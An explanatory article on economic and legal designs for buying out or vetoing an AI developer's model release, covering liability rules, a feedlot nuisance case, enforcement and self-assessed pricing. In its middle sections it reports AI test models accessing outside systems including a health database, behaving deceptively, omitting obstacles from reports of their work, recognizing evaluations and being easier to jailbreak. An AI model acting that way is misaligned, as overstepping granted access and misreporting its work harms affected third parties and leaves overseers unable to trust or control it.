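# Buying out or overriding an AI developer's release decision

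## What buying out or overriding a release decision means

A buyout right is a right to stop an AI developer from releasing a model by paying it a price that a rule sets in advance, whether or not the developer wants to sell. An override, or veto, is a power to stop the release without paying. Either one would take the final decision away from the developer. The argument for this is that the developer collects the profit from a release, while much of the possible harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. Most of the theory comes from economics and from nuisance law, which covers disputes over smoke, noise and smells.

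In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model that excels at finding security flaws in software. Software firms want it to help them fix their own products. A group of hospitals fears that criminals will use it to break into old hospital systems before anyone can fix them. This is a contested release, meaning a deployment that the developer wants and an outside party wants to stop, delay or narrow. The hospitals could offer the developer money to change its plans, which it could refuse. If they held a buyout right, they could pay a set price to impose the change whether or not the developer agreed. Or they, or a regulator acting for them, could veto the release.

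The developer normally decides whether to release a model. In the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists, an executive order asks participating developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before the models first go to trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models the order covers, using a classified measure of their ability in cyber operations. Early access gives officials time to examine a model but does not by itself let them stop its release. Overrides do happen, and the one large example is the suspension of two models from the developer Anthropic in June 2026. No developer is known to sell outsiders a right to stop a release. The closest formal design, *Resourced Authority* (2026), would let an outside electorate halt deployed AI agents, but it does not cover catastrophic or irreversible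 harm.

### When stopping is worthwhile

Write *v* for the profit that the developer expects from the release, *b* for the benefit to users over and above what they pay, and *h* for the expected harm to outsiders. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of $200 billion in damage counts as $200 million. Economists call *h* an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the decision. Stopping the release is worthwhile when

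*h* > *v* + *b*.

Suppose that in the hospital case *v* is $40 million, *b* is $100 million and *h* is $200 million. Stopping the release costs the developer and the software firms a combined $140 million and spares the hospitals $200 million, a net gain of $60 million. A developer that considers only its own finances will release anyway, because it gains $40 million by doing so.

### Coase's argument that the parties could bargain

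The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that harm is reciprocal, so the natural response of restraining whoever causes it starts from the wrong question. He used the standard example of a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours: "To avoid the harm to B would inflict harm on A." Similarly, protecting the hospitals would harm the developer and the software firms. The question is which harm is larger, and the parties may be able to settle that by bargaining.

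In the hospital case, the developer would give up its release for anything above $40 million, and the software firms would pay up to $100 million to keep it. The hospitals would pay up to $200 million to stop it, so they can compensate both and still be better off. If the hospitals instead had the right to forbid the release, the developer and the software firms could offer them at most $140 million for permission, and the hospitals would refuse. The release stops in either case, but who holds the right affects who ends up richer. The hospitals pay at least $140 million for their safety if the developer has the right to release, and nothing if they have the right to forbid it.

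This result is close to true by definition. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) observed in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that it requires that there be no transaction costs, in a very broad sense. Everyone must have perfect knowledge, and nothing may impede negotiation or make it more costly. An AI release falls short of these conditions in several ways.

One is that someone with a stake may not take part in the bargaining. If the expected harm falls to $120 million, the release is worth allowing. If the software firms take part, they and the developer can together outbid the hospitals. If the firms stay away, the hospitals can pay the developer $50 million not to release, which leaves both better off but destroys $140 million of value to prevent $120 million of harm.

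A buyout can also fail because too many people are involved. Calabresi and Melamed imagined a town of 100,000 people, each willing to pay $100 for a park on land that belongs to 1,000 owners. The park is worth $10 million to the townspeople, and the owners value their parcels at $8,000 each, or $8 million in all, so a sale would benefit both sides, but it may still fail. Owners who guess that the town can pay more will hold out for more than $10,000 each, which pushes the total past $10 million. Even if the owners agree to take $8 million, the townspeople may fail to raise it, because each can claim to value the park little and hope that the others will pay. This second problem, free riding, is the bigger worry for a contested release, which usually involves one seller and a great many buyers. Calabresi and Melamed thought that 10,000 victims of pollution would have enormous difficulty getting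 together to buy out even one polluter.

The harm also need not have a single value in money, because what people will pay to prevent it depends on how much they have. Krier and Schwab (1995), in *Property Rules and Liability Rules*, described cases in which each side would refuse to sell the right if it held it at the start, but would not offer enough to buy it from the other side. Bargaining then cannot reveal who values the right most. People who could never raise $200 million to prevent a harm might well turn down $200 million to put up with it, so the result of the test *h* > *v* + *b* can depend on whether *h* is the most they would pay or the least they would accept.

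### The four rules

If bargaining often fails, the law has to do more than assign an entitlement and wait for the parties to trade it. In Calabresi and Melamed's account, the law decides both who holds the entitlement and how to protect it. Here, the entitlement is either the developer's freedom to release or the outsiders' freedom from the harm. Under a property rule, others can get the entitlement only by buying it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone can take it by paying a price set by an outside body, such as a court, even if the holder says it was worth more.

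Combining the two possible holders with the two kinds of protection gives four rules. Calabresi and Melamed wrote them for a polluter and a neighbour, and the table lists the equivalent rules for a developer and outsiders.

| Who holds the entitlement | Property rule | Liability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | **Rule one:** the developer may release only if the outsiders consent | **Rule two:** the developer may release but must pay the outsiders for the harm |
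| Developer | **Rule three:** the developer may release, and outsiders can stop it only at a price it accepts | **Rule four:** outsiders may stop the release but must pay the developer a set price |

Rule three applies when hospitals try to persuade the developer to sell. A buyout right is rule four. A veto resembles rule one, except that private holders of a veto could sell their consent, while a regulator normally may not. Calabresi and Melamed called an entitlement inalienable if its holder may not sell it, and they gave reasons for sometimes preferring inalienability to any price. If the harm to third parties is plainly so large that nobody would pay the price for causing it, a ban avoids the wasted work of setting that price. Some harms also have no money value that an outside body could set without being arbitrary. Both reasons would favour a plain veto for the most extreme risks from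 AI.

Rule two is ordinary liability for damage, and it gives the hospitals no power to stop a release. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm will hold back whenever *h* is larger than *v*. Since that comparison leaves out *b*, the developer would also hold back some releases whose benefit to users justified the risk. A developer can also pay damages only up to what it owns, which weakens the deterrent where the possible harm is largest.

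### Why anyone would want rule four

Rule four is unusual because the potential victims pay the source of the danger. Calabresi and Melamed noted that legal writers had overlooked it, and thought this was because courts would struggle to administer it. If only the neighbours who sue have to pay, the others benefit without paying. If one neighbour may sue and all who benefit must contribute, the court has to work out how much each of them gained. They expected rule four to come mostly from political bodies, which can prohibit an activity, compensate those who lose by the prohibition and raise the money through taxes.

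They still saw reasons to want rule four. The most useful one here is that rule two requires someone to value the harm to every victim, while rule four requires them to value one party's loss from stopping, which may be much easier to assess. This applies reasonably well to AI, since a developer has sales forecasts and accounts, whereas the expected harm from a new model may rest on a probability that some experts put at one in a hundred and others at one in a million. The advantage is only partial, because under rule four the outsiders still have to judge *h* for themselves before they decide whether to pay, and someone still has to divide the bill.

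Another reason is fairness. Calabresi and Melamed described a factory that burns cheap coal, dirties a rich part of town, employs poor workers and makes goods that the poor buy. An injunction or damages might close the factory, at the workers' expense. Leaving it alone might let the pollution continue even if the harm outweighs the savings from cheap coal. Under rule four, the rich homeowners can make the factory burn better coal if they pay for the change. If the factory was there before the houses, compensation also respects any claim it has from being there first. This argument is weaker for AI, because the people a new model endangers did not move next door to it and are not generally richer than the developer.

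Scholars have continued to debate whether forced sales at a set price work better than requiring consent, and Sherwin (2007) summarized the debate in *Property, Rules, and Property Rules*. Calabresi and Melamed thought property rules work better when bargaining costs are low and liability rules when they are high. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell strengthened the case for set prices by pointing out that the potential taker usually knows what the entitlement is worth to him, while the court does not. A liability rule lets him act on that knowledge, so even a price based on a rough average of the holder's loss can do better on average than giving the entitlement outright to either side. In rule four, the hospitals are the takers, and they would use what they know about the weaknesses in their own systems. However, Kaplow and Shavell assumed that the rough price is not systematically biased against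 the holder. Krier and Schwab pointed out that people take too often or too seldom when the court gets the price wrong.

If the price is set too low, outsiders can stop releases that are worth more than the harm avoided. Calabresi and Melamed gave this as the reason the law does not let thieves pay a fee to keep what they steal. A thief's willingness to pay an estimate of a thing's value does not show that it is worth more to him than to its owner.

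### The feedlot at Sun City

The Arizona Supreme Court independently arrived at something very like rule four while Calabresi and Melamed were working it out. *Spur Industries, Inc. v. Del E. Webb Development Co.* (1972) concerned a cattle feedlot and a retirement town some 15 miles west of Phoenix. Farmers had worked the area since about 1911, and the first pens on the site dated from 1956. In 1959 the property developer Del Webb bought about 20,000 acres of nearby farmland at $750 an acre to build the town, Sun City. Land on the edge of Phoenix then cost about $2,000 an acre, according to Collins's *Indemnification Of A Nuisance Defendant*. Spur Industries bought the feedlot in 1960 and expanded it from about 35 acres to 114.

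By 1967 the houses had spread south to within about 500 feet of the cattle. Spur was then feeding 20,000 to 30,000 animals, which could produce more than a million pounds of wet manure a day. Spur ran the feedlot well by industry standards, but the smell and flies still reached the town. Webb sued, complaining that more than 1,300 of its lots could not be sold for housing. The trial court ordered Spur to stop and awarded it no compensation.

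The Arizona Supreme Court upheld the order requiring Spur to leave for the sake of the residents. But because Webb had foreseeably brought those residents close to the smell, it had to "indemnify Spur for a reasonable amount of the cost of moving or shutting down." Collins reported that the court would have felt justified in giving Webb no relief at all if Webb had been the only injured party. According to a newspaper cutting kept by the Del Webb Sun Cities Museum (2024), the court's view was that Spur was moving in the public interest and not because it had done wrong.

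Lawyers have disagreed about what the court created. Two decades later, Reynolds asked in *Of Time and Feedlots* whether it was an ordinary use of a court's power to attach conditions to an injunction or a private power of eminent domain. Eminent domain is the power, normally the state's, to take property in return for compensation. He read the payment as a condition of the injunction, which would leave Webb free to decline both the injunction and the payment. Krier and Schwab classed the case as rule four but doubted the fit, because rule four implies that Webb could choose between paying and putting up with the smell, whereas the court ordered Webb to pay and Spur to move.

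The timing supports their doubt. Webb had sued for an injunction that would cost it nothing, and Spur had already shut down before the appeal was decided. Nobody had set a price either. The court sent that question back to the trial court in words that Collins found ambiguous, since one passage referred to a reasonable part of the cost of moving and another to the damages that followed from the injunction. So Webb never had to decide whether clean air was worth a known price, as the holder of a buyout right would have to do.

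The case also had a single company with the money and the motive to bring it alone, which few AI disputes would have. Del Webb stood to lose the sales of 1,300 lots. The residents who breathed the air were not parties and did not have to contribute. They had brought their own action against Spur, and the payment to Spur did not settle it. In the hospital case, there may be no single company like Del Webb, and the harm may be spread across thousands of hospitals and millions of patients, each with a small share.

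### When a purchase happens

Two more letters complete the notation. *P* is the price that outsiders must pay to stop the release, and *R* is the money that they can raise. A purchase happens when

*R* ≥ *P*.

This test differs from *h* > *v* + *b*, and the two can disagree. In the original hospital case, the harm is $200 million and stopping the release would be a clear gain. If the price equals the developer's lost profit of $40 million, but the hospitals collect only $30 million because each waits for the others to pay, the release goes ahead.

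A buyout can just as easily stop a release that should have gone ahead. Suppose free riding disappears and the hospitals can raise a sum equal to the whole harm, so that *R* = *h*. With the price still at $40 million, they will buy out any release whose expected harm is $40 million or more. But stopping is worthwhile only when the expected harm exceeds $140 million, because the software firms also lose $100 million. The hospitals would therefore wrongly stop every release with an expected harm from $40 million up to $140 million. *R* can also be larger than *h*. A rival developer that hopes to win the same customers might contribute, and its money would count towards the price even though the rival's gain is not a reduction in harm.

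Apart from exact ties, the tests agree in every case only if outsiders can raise exactly what the harm is worth (*R* = *h*) and the price covers the users' loss as well as the developer's (*P* = *v* + *b*). The first condition requires solving the free-rider problem. The second requires someone to estimate the benefit to users, which does not appear in the developer's accounts, and to decide who receives that part of the money. If the developer receives all of that part, the developer in the hospital case earns $40 million by releasing the model and $140 million by being stopped.

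## Deciding what is bought and making the purchase stick

The price *P* means little until the parties know what it buys. In the hospital case, stopping the release might mean keeping the model from the public for three months, letting only security firms use it, or retiring it. Each version costs the developer a different amount and removes a different share of the expected harm *h*. There is no actual sale to study, so the case for each wording is inferred from how OpenAI released and withheld its models in late 2026 and from ordinary contract practice.

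### Public release, internal use or further training

The narrowest purchase stops only public release. A breach would be easy to see, because a developer cannot sell a model to the public in secret. The price also stays low, since the developer may still test the model, repair it and use it in-house. But a model can harm outsiders before anyone releases it. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported incidents in which test versions of their models accessed third-party platforms online, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that one experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system's database. Hospitals that had paid only to stop a public release would not have been protected from such access.

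A purchase could also cover internal use, which has its own section in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's description of how a model doing research inside the company might cause damage. The model could alter test results or mislead researchers about an experiment, which could then weaken the safety measures on later models.

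The price rises if the agreement also covers internal use, because the developer loses the model's help with its own programming and research. A complete ban on internal use would also stop the testing that finds faults. The parties could instead allow testing and repair on systems with no internet connection. OpenAI has imposed a similar restriction on itself. Bloomberg reported that the company paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

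A ban on further training is the most restrictive option. It prevents the developer from turning the disputed model into a new one, but it also blocks repairs. Its price could approach the value of a whole line of research. Outsiders would struggle to detect a breach because training happens inside the developer's data centres.

### A delay, a narrower release or permanent withholding

A delay is worth buying when someone can use the time to reduce the harm. Suppose a 90-day delay costs the developer in the hospital case $8 million and the software firms $20 million. In that time, the hospitals repair enough old systems to cut the expected harm from $200 million to $60 million. The delay then prevents $140 million of harm at a cost of $28 million, a net gain of $112 million. Stopping the release permanently would gain only $60 million, because the software firms would never get the model.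 But if the hospitals repair nothing, the same danger returns on day 91 and the delay has wasted most of the $28 million.

A narrower release keeps more of the benefit to users. The developer could let software firms use the model to find and fix flaws while keeping criminals out. OpenAI already varies access in this way. According to thezvi, it planned to offer a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals of cybersecurity requests only to a small, separately approved group. But users may get round the restrictions. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 had become easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering requests it should refuse, and the company's adjustments only partly solved this. A narrow release may also be brief. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model went first to a limited set of organizations, but the company planned to offer it to all paying ChatGPT users within days. A buyer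 would therefore need to set both the list of permitted users and the earliest date for extending it.

Permanent withholding makes sense when no amount of preparation would reduce the harm. But if the agreement covers only one model, it may achieve little more than a delay would, because developers replace their models quickly. A buyer could pay to have a model withheld forever when the developer would have retired it within a year anyway.

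### Why nobody can buy back published weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can end public access by switching the service off. Once it publishes them, other people can keep copies, so a buyer can no longer end public access by paying the developer.

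Once the weights are published, the buyer could not reliably pay people to delete them, because it could not identify everyone who downloaded them or check that they had deleted every copy. Since copying costs almost nothing, an offer of payment would also encourage people to make more copies. One holder who refuses can undo the purchase by publishing the weights again. A right to stop publication is therefore worth paying for only before the weights are published. Afterwards, neither a court order nor a refund can restore the buyer's position.

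Even if a model stays on the developer's servers, another company can collect its answers and train a new model on them, which is called distillation. A buyer who stops a service after its launch cannot retrieve answers that other companies have already collected. OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorized distillation for GPT-6.2, according to thezvi.

### One named model or its successors

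OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a promise about one named model might achieve little. On September 28, 2026, the company confirmed that it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Rai, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI gave no new release date.

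OpenAI still planned to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, the Bulgarian newspaper 24chasa's summary of the Journal's report. A base model is the product of the first and largest stage of training. The developer trains it further to make the versions it sells.

The replacements came quickly. The day after OpenAI announced that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it upgraded Sol, its cheaper alternative to Astra, to GPT-6.1 at its developer conference, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. On November 17, 50 days after the cancellation was announced, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, where it had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the new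 Astra as its model "for your hardest projects". Bloomberg did not report which base model GPT-6.2 Astra uses, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that OpenAI developed it directly from GPT-6.1 Astra.

No outsider paid OpenAI to drop GPT-6.1 Astra, so the episode does not test a buyout right. But if someone had bought a 90-day delay of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, OpenAI could have released GPT-6.2 Astra 40 days before the delay ended without breaching the agreement.

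It is less clear whether the replacement was safer. OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, said that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as the already released GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model does what its users intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembled one of the faults that had led OpenAI to abandon GPT-6.1 Astra. A buyer might reasonably accept a repaired successor, but would want someone other than the developer to confirm the repair.

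One remedy is to define the banned model by descent, so that the promise covers anything the developer trains from the same base model or on the disputed model's outputs. Training records could settle most disputes. The developer could still avoid the promise by training a new base model from scratch, and the definition would also cover small, harmless products that share the base.

Another is to define it by capability, so that the promise covers any model from that developer that can do what the disputed one can. OpenAI's safety rules offer a possible threshold. *Path to Astra* classes a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Both GPT-6.2 models meet that threshold. Only Astra meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so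 a promise based on self-improvement would not have covered Sol. Yet Webtekno reported that Sol scored within half a point of Astra, at about a fifth of the cost, on a test of whether programmers would accept a model's code.

Evaluators can also disagree about the same ability. The UK's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier in cybersecurity, while the testing firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. A model may also score below its actual ability. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being evaluated, and thezvi suspected that this had lowered its scores on biological tasks. A developer selling a promise about capability would benefit if its next model scored just below the agreed threshold. The agreement should therefore name the test and the tester in advance, and let the tester examine the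 model in conditions that resemble ordinary use.

A broad definition of the banned model works best with a short ban. Models improve so fast that a permanent ban on anything as capable as GPT-6.1 Astra could soon keep OpenAI from selling any competitive model, and the buyer would have to pay for that. A 90-day ban with the same definition costs far less and still prevents OpenAI from quickly releasing a substitute. It binds only OpenAI, so a rival may release something similar.

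### Who may buy, and when

If anyone may buy out a release decision, people who notice a danger can act without first persuading an official, but a rival could also use the right to protect its own sales. Limiting purchases to bodies that represent the people at risk, such as a hospital association or a public health agency, makes such misuse harder. Someone then has to decide which bodies qualify, and people facing a danger nobody foresaw may have no representative.

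The buyer also needs notice before a release. OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 system card on November 17 and launched both models the same day in ChatGPT Work, Codex and its service for software developers, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Outsiders who depended on the card would have had no time before launch to estimate the harm or raise money for a buyout. The US government can get 30 days of early access from participating developers, which offers a starting point for a notice period.

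There also has to be a deadline for buyouts, because customers cannot safely build a product on a model that an outsider might withdraw at any time. A late purchase also protects people less, since some of the harm may already have happened. A reasonable compromise would require the developer to announce a release date 30 days ahead and buyers to commit their money at least a week before that date.

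### Ways to enforce the promise

**Contract damages.** If the developer releases the model early, the buyers could sue it for breach of contract. Anyone can detect a public launch, but a banned internal project may be known only to employees. Proving the loss is harder, because a hospital that suffers an attack would have to show that the attackers used this model and would have failed without it. A refund alone would be too weak to deter a breach. If the developer sells a 90-day delay for $8 million and demand then rises so that an immediate release would earn it $20 million, it could return the $8 million and still gain $12 million. The contract can set a larger sum for breach in advance, although common-law courts may refuse to enforce it as a penalty. A court order to withdraw the model would protect the hospitals better than damages, provided that the developer still controls the weights.

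These remedies assume that the developer signed a contract. Under a buyout right, the developer may not want to sell, so the terms would have to be imposed by a law or by an agreement it accepted earlier.

**Escrow.** Instead of paying at once, the buyers could give the money to a neutral third party, who pays the developer as it keeps its promise. Write *E* for the money that the developer would forfeit by breaking the promise on a given day, and *G* for what it would gain. Escrow alone deters a breach only while

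*E* > *G*.

Suppose the third party pays the $8 million evenly over 90 days. By day 45, $4 million remains unpaid. If the cost of the delay also accrues evenly, releasing on that day would earn the developer about $4 million, so it has no clear reason to wait. If the third party instead holds back most of the money until after the delay, the amount still unpaid (*E*) stays higher than the gain from early release (*G*) for most of the period. A permanent promise is harder to secure because the developer has nothing left to forfeit after the last payment.

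The third party can stop payment when it sees a public launch, but it would need an inspector's report to detect secret internal use. It should not rely on the buyers' word, because they could then get their money back just by alleging a breach.

A developer could put its promise not to release a model in its charter, the document that sets out how the company must govern itself. But the owners could later amend the charter and release the model without breaking any rule still in force. Even a clause that forbids amendment may not hold if all the shareholders want to remove it. If a nonprofit body is responsible for enforcing the promise, its directors can decide not to. Creditors would resist a provision that destroyed the company's model or chips if the company broke the promise, and the government probably would too.

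A stronger version would give an outsider special shares whose votes are required for any amendment. The outsider could still sell its consent. Lawyers and shareholders can spot an amendment in the company's records, but the public may learn of it late unless the charter requires advance notice.

An independent inspector could examine access logs, training records and computing usage. Signs of a breach would include staff using the model for ordinary work, a training run that starts from the banned base model, or gaps in the logs. Employees could report what the records leave out. The inspector would still depend heavily on the developer's own knowledge, which can be incomplete. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it was still reviewing what its newer models had done during testing and, as Rai reported, expected it might find more incidents.

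**Licensed chips.** The most ambitious method would enforce the promise through hardware. A chip would run only while it held a valid licence, a digitally signed file with an expiry date. If the developer broke the agreement, the issuer would withhold the next licence. The issuer could require several signatures, which would give each signer a veto. The closest detailed proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), which Aarne and Petrie (2025, *Part III*) examined as a tool for international agreements. Each AI chip would carry a second processor that could verify or restrict what the chip did, inside a case designed to resist tampering.

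A developer could break such a system by tampering with the chips or by running the model on unlicensed ones. Aarne and Petrie proposed that inspectors monitor the factories, keep a register of chips and test a random sample, while intelligence agencies look for secret data centres. If inspectors sample a share *p* of all chips, the chance that they pick at least one of *n* compromised chips is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

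Sampling one chip in 1,000 would give a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one compromised chip if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 1 per cent chance if there were ten. This matters for a buyout because Aarne and Petrie thought that a forbidden training programme would require many compromised chips, whereas a few could be enough for a forbidden deployment. Stealing a model's weights might take only one. Sampling therefore protects best against secret training and is much weaker against a leak, which nobody could reverse.

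The complete system was still a proposal when Aarne and Petrie wrote in April 2025. Security modules and tamper-resistant parts that companies already used, mostly for commercial purposes, could supply some of its features, but the two expected many of these to be too weak for agreements between distrustful states. They thought the first versions might be improvised. Letting a licence for the whole chip expire would also shut down the developer's other products along with the disputed model. For now, a buyer who wanted a 90-day delay would have to rely on money, inspection and the courts.

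### A model term sheet for a 90-day delay

The illustrative terms below apply to the hospital case and assume a price of $8 million. They would need adapting to local law.

| Term | Gap that it closes |
|---|---|
| **Notice.** The developer announces the release date 30 days ahead and gives qualified buyers its safety findings. | Outsiders learn of the danger only on launch day. |
| **Buyer.** A recognized hospital body may buy up to seven days before that date. Rival developers may not buy or contribute. | A competitor buys a delay to protect its sales, or the threat of a purchase never ends. |
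| **Delay.** For 90 days from the announced date, nobody outside the developer may use the model, except security firms on an agreed list. | The developer calls a wide launch a "preview", or counts time when the model was not ready. |
| **Weights.** The developer may not publish the weights or transfer them to anyone. | A copy escapes that no payment or court order can recall. |
| **Successors.** The delay also covers models that share the base model or learned from the disputed model's outputs, and any other model from the developer that reaches the same score on a named cybersecurity test. | The developer releases a close substitute under a new name. |
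| **Internal use.** Staff may test and repair the model only on systems without internet access. | The model harms outsiders before its release. |
| **Inspection.** An independent inspector sees access logs and training records, and employees may report to the inspector in confidence. | The developer breaks the terms where the public cannot see. |
| **Payment.** A third party pays $2 million on day 45 and $6 million on day 120, after the inspector's final report. | The developer has little left to lose near the end, or hides a late breach. |
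| **Breach.** The developer forfeits unpaid money, returns what it has received and pays a further sum fixed in advance. The buyer may also seek an immediate court order. | An early release earns more than the developer would have to refund. |
| **Changes.** The terms bind subsidiaries and any later owner of the model. Amendments need the buyer's consent and public notice, and must comply with competition law. | The developer moves the model to another company, or the parties quietly renegotiate. |
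| **End.** The developer may release the model on day 91. Any further delay requires a new purchase at a newly set price. | A temporary delay becomes permanent at no extra cost. |

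## Setting the price in advance

Nobody can use a buyout right until *P* has a value. Setting *P* equal to *v*, the developer's expected profit, would leave the developer no worse off. But the developer knows *v* far better than anyone else, and it will overstate *v* if it receives whatever figure it reports. Four methods are meant to address this problem. Nobody is known to have used any of them to price an AI release, so the evidence comes from land, patents and coal-fired power stations.

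| Method | Procedure | Information needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-assessment** | The developer names a price, pays tax on it and must accept that price from a qualified buyer | The chance that someone would buy at the developer's true value | Too high if the tax is low, too low if the tax is high |
| **Appraisal** | A court or expert estimates the developer's loss | Sales forecasts, costs and comparable sales | Erratic, or consistently low |
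| **Auction with a few real sales** | Outsiders bid for the asset, a few winners receive it, and the bids set the price for the rest | Bidders who can judge the profit | Careless or inflated bids |
| **Reverse auction** | Owners compete to be paid for stopping | Several comparable owners and a measure of the harm that each would avoid | Too high with few bidders, and the wrong owners stop if the measure is poor |

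### A price the developer names and pays tax on

In 1965 the economist Arnold Harberger proposed that owners assess their own property for tax. An owner could name any value but would have to sell to anyone who offered that amount. The basic idea goes back at least to ancient Rome, according to Overcoming Bias' *Yay Stability Rents*. *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2016) extended Harberger's proposal from a way of raising revenue to a general form of ownership, with a register of values and a right for any buyer to force a sale.

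For a contested release, the developer would name a price *p* when it announced its launch date, and would pay a share *t* of that price as tax. A qualified buyer could then stop the release by paying *p*. The developer would pay more tax if it set a high price, but if it set a low one, it might lose the release for less than it is worth.

At the right tax rate, these two pressures balance exactly at the true value. Write *q*(*p*) for the chance that someone buys at price *p*, which never rises as the price goes up. The developer receives *p* if someone buys and *v* if nobody does, and it pays the tax either way. Its expected return is

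*q*(*p*)*p* + (1 − *q*(*p*))*v* − *tp*,

which is the same as

(1 − *t*)*v* + (*q*(*p*) − *t*)(*p* − *v*).

Only the second part depends on the price the developer names, and it is zero when *p* = *v*. Suppose the tax rate *t* equals *q*(*v*), the chance of a purchase at the true value. If the developer names more than *v*, then *p* − *v* is positive and *q*(*p*) − *t* is zero or negative, so their product cannot be positive. If it names less than *v*, the signs reverse and the product still cannot be positive, so the developer cannot do better than to name *v*.

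*Ownership of the Means of Production* (Weyl and Zhang, 2016) proved this result and explained it as a balance between buying and selling. In effect, the owner sells a share *q* of the asset to buyers and buys a share *t* from the government, both at the price it names. The owner wants a high price if it sells more than it buys, and a low price if it buys more than it sells. When the two shares are equal, it gains nothing by raising or lowering the price.

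Suppose a release is worth $100 million to the developer, and the most that outsiders would pay to stop it is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $200 million. If the developer names a price of *p* million dollars, the chance of a purchase is 1 − *p*/200. Without a tax, the developer maximizes its expected gain, (1 − *p*/200)(*p* − 100), which is zero at 100 and 200 and peaks halfway between them, so it names $150 million. Outsiders who would pay $120 million then cannot stop the release, although stopping it is worth more to them than the release is to the developer. With a tax at rate *t*, the developer's best price is 150 − 100*t*. At *t* = 0.5, which equals the chance of a purchase at $100 million, the developer names $100 million, the release's value to it.

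The tax then takes $50 million, half the value of the release. In Weyl and Zhang's model, an owner keeps investing only until an extra dollar of value costs 1 − *t* dollars, where *t* is the tax rate. At a 50 per cent rate, the developer would pass up any improvement that cost more than 50 cents for each dollar of value it added.

A lower tax rate keeps most of the benefit. At 25 per cent, the developer names a price of $125 million, which removes three-quarters of the loss from overpricing, because the first purchases that a tax makes possible are the most valuable. Weyl and Zhang suggested setting the rate at about half the share of similar assets that already change hands each year. They calculated that for ordinary durable assets this would be about 2.5 per cent a year and would raise the value the assets created by about 4 per cent. Nobody trades rights to stop AI releases, so there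 is no turnover rate on which to base the tax.

A single tax rate for every release would also overprice the releases that people most want to stop and make the least worrying ones almost free to block. At 10 per cent, the developer in the example names $140 million for a model worth $100 million. A harmless model might also be worth $100 million, but outsiders would stop it in only 4 per cent of cases even if stopping it were free. Naming its true value would cost the developer $10 million in tax. If the developer named almost nothing, the expected loss would be at most about $4 million, so it does better with a token price.

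Weyl and Zhang acknowledged that no single rate makes every owner honest. In their simulations of ordinary markets, a rate equal to the average chance of a sale still allocated assets well. That chance probably varies more across AI releases, because a few attract intense opposition and most attract none. A regulator could set a separate rate for each release, but it would need to estimate *q*(*v*) without knowing *v*.

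Posner and Weyl did not intend their system for intellectual property, where they thought incentives were more complicated, and an AI model is largely intellectual property. They also favoured lower tax rates where an asset's value depends on investments that outsiders cannot easily observe. Much of the work on a new model is hard for outsiders to observe, and a lower rate would leave more of the overpricing in place.

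### Hanson's fee for taking a release back

Owners may fear a system in which anyone can take their property at any time. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a safeguard in *Fine Grain Futarchy Zoning Via Harberger Taxes*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. The person who takes a property must immediately name a new value for it. The previous owner can then quickly reclaim it by paying 1 per cent of that new value, but should then name a higher price, or someone could take it again the next day.

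Suppose the developer in the hospital case mistakenly sets a price of $30 million on a release worth $40 million. The hospitals pay it, and say they would let the release go ahead for $200 million. Under Hanson's rule, the developer could undo the sale for $2 million and raise its price to $40 million. If the hospitals buy again, the mistake will have cost the developer $2 million instead of $10 million, ignoring the tax.

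Hanson later decided that owners hardly needed the rule, because he expected speculators to buy anything underpriced and offer to sell it back. The two sides could also take the property from each other at rising prices until one gave up, much as in an auction. This is less reassuring for an AI release, where there may be only one qualified buyer and the developer could lose customers while the two sides traded offers.

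He also concluded that the rule should not apply when someone buys many properties as a block. An owner who reclaimed one plot could raise its price sharply and threaten to ruin the whole purchase. A buyout that covers a model and its close successors is such a block. If the developer could reclaim a single successor, the hospitals would have got very little for their money.

Hanson would also let landowners declare a separate value for each proposed zoning change, and this part of his scheme may be more useful here. An AI developer could similarly name $8 million for a 90-day delay and $40 million for permanent withholding. Each figure would need its own tax, because the developer could inflate an untaxed one at no cost.

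### What landowners declared in Taiwan

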